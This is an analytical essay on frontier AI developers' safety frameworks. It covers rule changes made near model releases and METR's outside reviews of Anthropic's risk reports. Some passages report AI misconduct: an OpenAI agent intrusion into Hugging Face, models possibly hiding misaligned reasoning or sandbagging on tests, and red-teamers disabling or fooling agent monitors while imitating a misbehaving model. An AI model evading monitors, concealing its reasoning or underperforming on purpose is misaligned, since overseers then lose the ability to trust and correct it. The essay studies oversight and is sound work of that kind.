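*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI first released in December 2025, scores the policies themselves. It covers twelve developers and uses 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it fulfils in exemplary detail. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

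The median score was 18%, and no company scored above 34%. The scores are low partly because of the standard, which the researchers call aspirational because the older industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, so the standard does not fully explain the low scores.

Some of the lowest scores were for rules that might protect an unwelcome safety assessment. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

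The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third. One researcher made the first assessment in three of the areas and another in the fourth, and two more checked all the scores. The researchers published their reasons for the scores, so readers can check whether G42's is generous.

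#### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a wider range of conduct, using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. It uses evidence available up to 3 June 2026, including public documents, news reports, and a survey that five of the companies answered.

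Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). They decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the area scores.

| Developer | *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
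| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not scored | F (0.33) |

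The index partly measures agreement with the institute's views. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could be fully open about its models and still do badly on both. Small differences also mean little, because the institute's text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ while its table converts the same score to a C.

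Both rankings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but they are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and drew on its evidence. The rankings differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks and found Meta's commitments more explicit than Google DeepMind's. The institute also considered tests, research and past conduct, and found Google DeepMind well ahead in those areas, so a detailed policy evidently does not always go with good conduct.

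#### What the scores leave out

Neither study measures how often a company follows its reviewers' advice. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, but this criticism of the rule would apply equally if OpenAI's leaders had never used the power. A company could also earn a high score for a strict rule that its executives secretly ignore.

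The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. The SaferAI researchers write that they may overrate companies that make detailed promises but follow through poorly, and underrate careful companies that publish little. They think outsiders need independent audits to tell the two apart.

Checking promises also puts companies that make more of them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's detailed policy gave critics a specific rule to hold it to in the case of Mythos Preview, while DeepSeek can't be accused of breaking a safety framework because it doesn't have one. This is a good reason to read a count of broken promises alongside the framework scores, which penalise vague policies.

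At the time of SaferAI's assessment, six companies had not published the framework they committed to in Seoul. One of them, Mistral, still had none when the institute collected its evidence in 2026. These are among the clearest mismatches between promise and conduct, because they do not depend on what counts as a frontier model or a public deployment.

OpenAI reported in the index that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed how its external tests related to internal deployment, so OpenAI may have been unusually hasty, or it may just have disclosed more than the others.

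## Rules rewritten close to a release

A developer can change its rules so that a release complies with them. Anyone who then checks the decision against the current framework will find that it complies, and only a comparison of the decision with the previous version will show the mismatch.

Such comparisons are easiest for Anthropic, which keeps its old policies online. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), ends with a dated list of changes.

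| Date of change | What changed | Nearest release or assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic extends the interval between full evaluations from three months to six | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next safety level in advance | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion and adds a clause about rivals | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 |
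| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic shortens the list of thieves its security must stop | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | First internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, the same day |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic rewords its threshold for novel weapons | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic rewords its threshold for automated AI research | Cut-off date of the August Risk Report, 15 July 2026 |

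A short gap between a rule change and a release proves little. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and releases models often, so almost any change will fall near a release. It matters more whether the old rule would have stopped or delayed the release, and what the company already knew about the model when it changed the rule.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

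In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Before training an ASL-3 model, it would decide which abilities counted as ASL-4 and prepare "warning sign evaluations" to detect a model approaching them. The company wanted to know how to recognise each level of danger before building a model at the level below.

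Anthropic dropped the promise 52 days before it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so defining tests one level ahead would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moves to stronger safeguards. The summary on its website called the revision "minor updates" and did not mention the dropped promise, which was disclosed only in the policy document.

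When Obsolete asked about this, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the warning tests were still missing. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to write those tests before training Opus 4. Doing so would probably have delayed the model rather than stopped it.

Anthropic can make a good case that it kept the literal terms of its promise to prepare one level ahead, since it applied ASL-3 as a precaution and never determined that Opus 4 had reached that level. But such a promise is most useful when nobody is sure which level a model has reached.

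The change of 14 May 2025 concerned theft by insiders. Under the earlier text, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Under the new text, it no longer had to stop insiders who were either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 security standard.

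Anthropic argued that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a stolen copy has no filters and the thief could pass it on to anyone. Public documents don't show whether Anthropic's security already met the earlier standard. If it did, the revision was as minor as the company said. Otherwise, the revision let Anthropic launch on schedule and still comply.

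Anthropic had once before loosened rules that it had failed to meet. In October 2024, it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy, a disclosure few companies make. Its new policy resolved two of them by relaxing the requirements. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late, a trivial delay, and the new policy doubled the interval between evaluations. Its tests in one area could not establish the required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, and the new policy dropped that margin. Anthropic dealt with the other two shortfalls by clarifying an ambiguous rule and keeping better track of weak testing methods.

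### The pledge to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risk acceptable. The sentence opens both *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the pledge. The company now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding safeguards in the second group. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

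Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many readers thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the earlier versions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic started with strong protections and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same, or if it has a clear lead.

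Two duties to delay remain, both for models that reach the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make such an argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither duty applies when Anthropic has no significant lead and at least one of these competitors cannot make such an argument.

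Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, "has not yet arisen". So it changed the rule before it had to break it, which is more honest than changing it afterwards. But a related rule was already close to taking effect. It required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them, for any model over a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

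Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold and dropped the requirement for an affirmative case. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had committed to such reports when it launched the previous model, to avoid relying on a doubtful judgement about the threshold. The public therefore got most of the analysis that an affirmative case would have contained, but Anthropic no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

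Williams and Freund at first opposed the rewrite but came to support it on balance. They think Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case, and that an honest weak promise is better than a strong one the company would not keep. They also accept Anthropic's argument that the old rule could corrupt the assessment record. If reaching a threshold triggers a very costly safeguard or a halt, a company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached it.

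This is the best argument for the change, because a record that nobody has a motive to falsify is worth more than a strict rule that depends on a falsified record. But it doesn't show that Anthropic had to give up so much. Williams and Freund themselves suggest less demanding commitments that it could have kept, such as board approval before the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic also wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that implementing ASL-3 had proved feasible, so a fixed requirement had got difficult work done at least once.

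Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay in developing new models. The delay will last until January, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety (Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*). This shows that a company can be cautious without a pledge, but it can also end a voluntary delay at any time, and outsiders could not call that a breach.

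### Two thresholds with new wording

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2026 it rewrote the one for novel weapons. The old wording appears in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

| | Before 26 May 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" people create and use novel weapons | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom such work requires |
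| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

The change in the first row makes the threshold harder to reach, because a model can greatly help a weapons team without replacing a world-leading specialist. The change in the last row makes it easier, because a less destructive weapon now counts. Critics have focused on the first change. thezvi thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

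According to The Next Web, Anthropic stated in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The models may well have met the old threshold's standard for help. It is less certain that they would have met the full threshold, because it also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19.

Even if the models had reached the threshold, Anthropic could still have released them. Under both wordings, reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, and to advising policymakers on the threat. According to gentic.news, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released two weeks after the rewording, had not reached the novel-weapons threshold, but it introduced protections for that threshold anyway. The rewording seems to have changed the models' classification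 more than their safeguards, so this is a poor example of a release that was possible only because the threshold moved.

Anthropic also kept "significantly help" as the test in its threshold for known weapons. According to hugobowne's summary in *CB Threat Models*, it had assessed Mythos Preview as likely to have crossed that threshold. If Anthropic were simply rewriting every inconvenient threshold, it would have started with this one.

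#### Automated AI research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more often. In February 2026, the threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean either doubling the output of researchers or doubling the pace at which AI improves. In April, Anthropic chose the second meaning. If in a normal year models gain a factor of 3 from more computing power and a factor of 3 from better algorithms, they improve by a factor of 9 (3 × 3). At double the pace, they would improve by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

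The April version required the actual pace to be double the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Since July, the actual pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much. Suppose progress on some index once held at 10 points a year before AI contributed much, would have slowed to 6 by now without AI, and is 13 with AI's help. That pace meets the April test, because 13 is more than twice 6, but not the July test, which requires 20.

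Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that AI which only offsets a slowdown from other causes need not lead to it. This reasoning about the threshold's purpose is sound. The July version also requires that even greater acceleration "seems likely", whereas the April version required only that it could happen. Both edits made the threshold harder to reach. They came a week before the cut-off date of a Risk Report in which Anthropic had to decide whether it had reached the threshold. The company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures.

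In November 2026, however, Anthropic declared the threshold met. In a stock-market filing on 10 November, it said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest release, that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's general direction.

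The declaration is evidence against the simplest accusation, that Anthropic will always move a threshold rather than admit reaching it. But it came after the February rewrite had made the consequences of that admission much less demanding. Anthropic must now log its own AI development extensively, do security research, run alignment tests and produce externally reviewed reports. Under the 2025 policy, if a model had caused such an acceleration, Anthropic would have needed to have the required safeguards in place or wait until it did, unless it used its escape clause. The February rewrite therefore matters more than any later change of wording.

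### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework the day before it released o3 and o4-mini. The revision removed persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, from the risks OpenAI assesses before release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of use and watch for violations after release.

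An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI said this seemed reasonable, because persuasion is hard to measure before release and less clearly catastrophic than a biological weapon. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology described the wider worry that companies might drop a risk from their rules just as their models came close to posing it.

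OpenAI is not publicly known to have blocked any model because of its persuasion score, so the April releases would probably have gone ahead without the change. Nine days after publishing the framework, OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that it soon had to withdraw. The old persuasion tests might well have missed that problem too, but the episode suggests that a model's influence over its users deserved more attention before release.

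OpenAI also wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions. The framework does require OpenAI to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

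A published exception is better than a secret one, because outsiders can see when the company uses it. But this one still lets OpenAI lower its requirements in response to what the least careful developer does, and OpenAI alone judges whether the conditions hold. If two developers had such clauses, each could repeatedly cite the other's weaker safeguards to reduce its own without breaking a rule.

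Goldman and Kahn add that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, but would now release a "high-risk" one with suitable safeguards. This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because the labels measure different things. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while High in the new framework describes the model's ability before safeguards are applied.

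When OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, it had already concluded that Astra might be Critical, and it released Astra before publishing a new version. The practical changes so far have mostly been restrictive, although the timing invites suspicion. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November, OpenAI published requirements to train frontier models without internet access and to be able to stop their output in research clusters within 35 seconds. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)).

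### Telling a correction from an excuse

Developers wrote the first thresholds before anyone had much experience testing for these dangers, and some were bad. Anthropic's February 2026 definition of automated research could be read in two ways. Keeping a bad threshold for consistency would waste effort on the wrong risk. thezvi, who criticizes many of these changes, concedes that companies will never write a strict rule if they aren't allowed to relax it later.

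A threshold is useful because the company agrees, before it knows the results, that if they are bad it will do something it would rather not do. If it reconsiders the threshold whenever a model comes close, the agreement no longer binds it. thezvi expects Anthropic and its rivals to change or ignore a threshold when the model that crosses it seems harmless, and to act cautiously with a risky model even if it crosses none. He thinks their release decisions have been good so far, but he wants them to honour thresholds even when doing so seems silly, because people rushing towards a launch are good at finding reasons to dismiss a result.

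Four questions help distinguish the two cases. Did the company change the rule before it knew the relevant results? Did it give its reasons publicly? Did someone outside the group that decides on releases approve the change? Has the company ever made its rules stricter?

| Change | Before the results? | Public reasons? | Outside approval? | Anything stricter in the same revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
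| Next-level promise, March 2025 | Unclear | Yes, in the changelog | Board | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| Insider theft, May 2025 | Unlikely | Yes | Board | No |
| Pause pledge, February 2026 | Partly | Yes, at length | Board | Regular Risk Reports, including on some internal models |
| Novel weapons, May 2026 | Unlikely | One phrase | Board | Less destructive weapons now count |
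| Automated research, July 2026 | Unlikely | Yes | Board | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Unlikely | Yes | Not known | More emphasis on self-replication and evading safeguards |

The entries on timing are inferences from the dates, since neither company publishes when its testers finished. The entries on approval follow from Anthropic's rules, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two people also decide on releases, but they cannot change a rule without the board's approval.

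Anthropic does well at explaining its rule changes publicly and approving them formally, and it has tightened its rules several times. In April 2026, for instance, it let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Its weak point is the timing of its changes. The insider exemption looks worst, because Anthropic made it days before the standard first applied and tightened nothing in the same revision.

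Two easy practices would help with timing. A company could apply a looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to test, and for the first few releases after a change it could report each model's result under both the old and new wording. Anthropic came close to the second practice in August, when it disclosed that its models might give significant uplift. If it had added a sentence on whether they would have met the full earlier threshold, readers could have judged the rewording for themselves.

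## Outside reviewers who saw the evidence behind an assessment

Outsiders can compare a published rating with a published threshold, but they need to see the underlying evidence to tell whether the company had good grounds for the rating. METR saw much of the evidence behind the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that deals with automated research. In its review of 8 May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

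### How Anthropic reached "very low"

AI could take over research and development in fields such as energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself. Progress might then become fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or AI systems with dangerous goals might use new technology to escape human control. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe "very low".

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet match its entry-level researchers and was therefore far from automating all of its AI research. Anthropic treats AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it concluded that the model could not automate those either.

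Automated tests gave this argument little support. Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set. A score below that limit would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady.

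The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). Anthropic included people from general research channels and maintenance roles because earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. Some of the respondents' experience was with versions of the model before the final one.

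The staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. But they thought it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and that it knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic summarised the answers to the main question: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

### A missing answer counted as a no

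At first, only 11 of the 16 chose the answer "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then messaged the other five directly to clarify what they meant. In the model's system card, Anthropic disclosed the five answers and explained that these people had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The summary in the Risk Report left all of this out.

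One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR learned this from correspondence with Anthropic, which said the person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may well be right, but then the person did not say that the model falls short of the threshold. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

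METR classed the miscount as a significant issue that did not change the main conclusion. Omitting the first round of answers probably misled readers more. Nearly a third of respondents had initially given a more worrying answer, but the phrase "none of the participants" suggests that the staff had agreed from the start.

### What the survey could not rule out

The survey would have been weak evidence even with a correct count, because its lowest answer covered every probability below 50%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write any percentage.

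In Anthropic's partial defence, replacing a junior researcher is much easier than automating a whole company's research, so a 45% chance of the first would not mean a 45% chance of catastrophe. But METR also questioned whether full automation was the right test. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, AI progress could still accelerate enormously, so a model could become dangerous well before it met Anthropic's standard.

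The survey's wording also encouraged staff to rule the danger out. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told respondents that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that safety level "out or in". In the table with the crucial question, Anthropic asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do, but considered it a minor issue.

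METR likewise rated the selective follow-up as minor. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it received only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the procedure could bias the result. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, but Anthropic did not go back to them. The follow-up could therefore correct only mistakes that overstated the model's capability. Contacting all 16 would have avoided this bias with little extra effort.

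A larger survey would only partly help. After running randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, METR doubted that people can judge the effect on their own work. In its own survey, 349 technical workers typically thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR warned that the true effect might be smaller. It therefore recommended that Anthropic also report measures that do not depend on opinion, such as spending on AI research and the efficiency of its algorithms over time.

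### Agreement with the conclusion but not the argument

METR rated the main claims separately for the quality of the reasoning and for whether it agreed.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not very close to doing so | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
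| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR was unsure about the step from the model's limits to the level of risk, but still accepted the conclusion because it had other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared further results and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found reassuring but not sufficient. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

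The months of public use came after the release decision, so they could not have informed it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February with a system card that drew on the same survey. The release matched the assessment record, whose conclusion was probably right, but its argument was too weak to support the confidence Anthropic expressed.

This does not mean METR would have advised against the release. Without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and called some of the problems "critical" if the answers had not satisfied it. Anthropic might have been able to supply the missing information within days. A review before the release would have given Anthropic a reason to try, but in May the model was already on sale.

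Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong also works poorly for the most serious dangers. It works if a model's abilities become apparent gradually and do limited harm along the way. A model that could cause a catastrophe might do so without such warning signs, and a clean record for one model is only weak evidence about a more capable successor. METR's review excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier, so by the time METR published its findings, they no longer covered Anthropic's most capable model.

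### The terms of the review, and the missing correction

METR started the review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement to the report. The supplement included Anthropic's internal review, the survey questions and details of the follow-up. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April.

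Under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review before publication and could remove sensitive information. It removed nothing, and METR could have disclosed any redactions. Anthropic could also veto publication, which METR describes as part of a pilot arrangement that it wants to end. METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been harder to hide.

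Anthropic let METR publish serious criticism, which is good evidence that it did not abuse its veto over publication in this case. But as long as companies have such vetoes, the published reviews may not be a fair sample of what reviewers found. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, but it depends on companies for access to their models and the tokens to run them.

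METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the supporting evidence out of the public report, and it did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. It said it lacked the expertise to investigate how soon AI might automate research in such fields.

On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic two finished reviews. One covered the Risk Report as it stood, and the other covered the text METR expected Anthropic to publish in response. The second review dropped two complaints from its main findings. One was about the miscounted answer. The other, a smaller one, was that Anthropic had asked staff to assume "modest" improvements to the scaffolding but had left out that word in the report. In the summary of the second review, METR therefore says it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR recommends that readers use the first review.

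It is unclear whether Anthropic ever made the correction. When METR published both reviews on 8 May, it still expected the public report to change. Anthropic's log of policy updates lists no corrected report up to 26 May, but the log mainly tracks changes to the policy itself, so it might not include one. METR promised another review if the new text differed in ways that affected its opinions. Its *Updates* page listed none by 23 November, which could mean either that Anthropic corrected the report as METR expected or that it made no correction.

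METR made the error easy to find by publishing both reviews. If it had released only the review written for the expected text, readers would have had to look for the miscount in a footnote and an appendix.

### METR's two earlier reviews of Anthropic

METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage, in which a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It was more satisfied with the sabotage evidence on Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

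METR's main doubt was about Anthropic's tests for misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended closer study of whether the model could recognise tests or hide misaligned reasoning. Here too, METR was more confident because the model had been in public use for several weeks without a major incident.

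For this review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. As with the later review, METR published one assessment of the original text, dated 11 February, and another of a revised text, dated 3 March.

The first of the three reviews covered a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2025) received unredacted drafts, written answers and a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and it interviewed key employees. Anthropic (2025) also asked METR and the internal team whether its redactions were appropriate. METR did not examine that question in the review of automated research.

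Anthropic edited the pilot report after reading the reviews, mainly to describe the existing situation more clearly rather than to add safeguards. METR published its review in October 2025, five months after Anthropic released Opus 4, but Apollo Research gave its advice on the same model before the release. Anthropic did not need the pilot report to meet its policy at the time, so the exercise was more a trial run than a check on a release decision.

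METR has continued the reviews, publishing one on 20 October about misalignment in the August 2026 Risk Report and another on 5 November about automated research. When thezvi wrote about the August report, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review. So far, outside reviews seem to depend largely on Anthropic's willingness to invite them.

### Reviews at other developers

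OpenAI has also given METR inside information, sometimes before a release. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR (2025) assessed the risks of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, before OpenAI released it that November.

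In these cases METR mostly formed its own judgement of the model, while in the Anthropic reviews it checked the company's written argument. The closest equivalent at OpenAI is METR's review of the experiments OpenAI ran to assess the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR published its recommendations and details of OpenAI's follow-up.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR said they "had no editorial control". It also said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

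These terms are better than a veto, and the exercise covered models in internal use, which reviews tied to a public release can miss. But METR was assessing risk across companies and did not check whether Google's or Meta's own assessment records were sound. METR's lists of its work include no review of a risk assessment that either company wrote. They do include three evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, all done without those developers' involvement.

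After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders unusually deep access, which can show what went wrong but came too late to prevent the harm. Three investigators, one of them a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Semafor reports that they obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

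### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company, ideally while its staff are still writing the assessment. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI.

METR had tried something similar at Anthropic months before the promise. One of its researchers spent three weeks there testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model might, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) noted that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks. Current models may have to do much of their planning where monitors can read it, so they would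 find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

On 22 October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's announcement does not connect this work to Altman's pledge, and its list of posts up to 23 November includes no permanent placement at either company.

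Both exercises tested safeguards for a few weeks, which is useful but narrower than checking a release decision. An evaluator who could read the survey answers before Anthropic summarised them might have caught the miscount before publication. To catch such errors regularly, embedded evaluators would need access to draft assessments, enough time to review them before sign-off, and the right to publish their disagreements without the company's permission.

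## Corrections made after release

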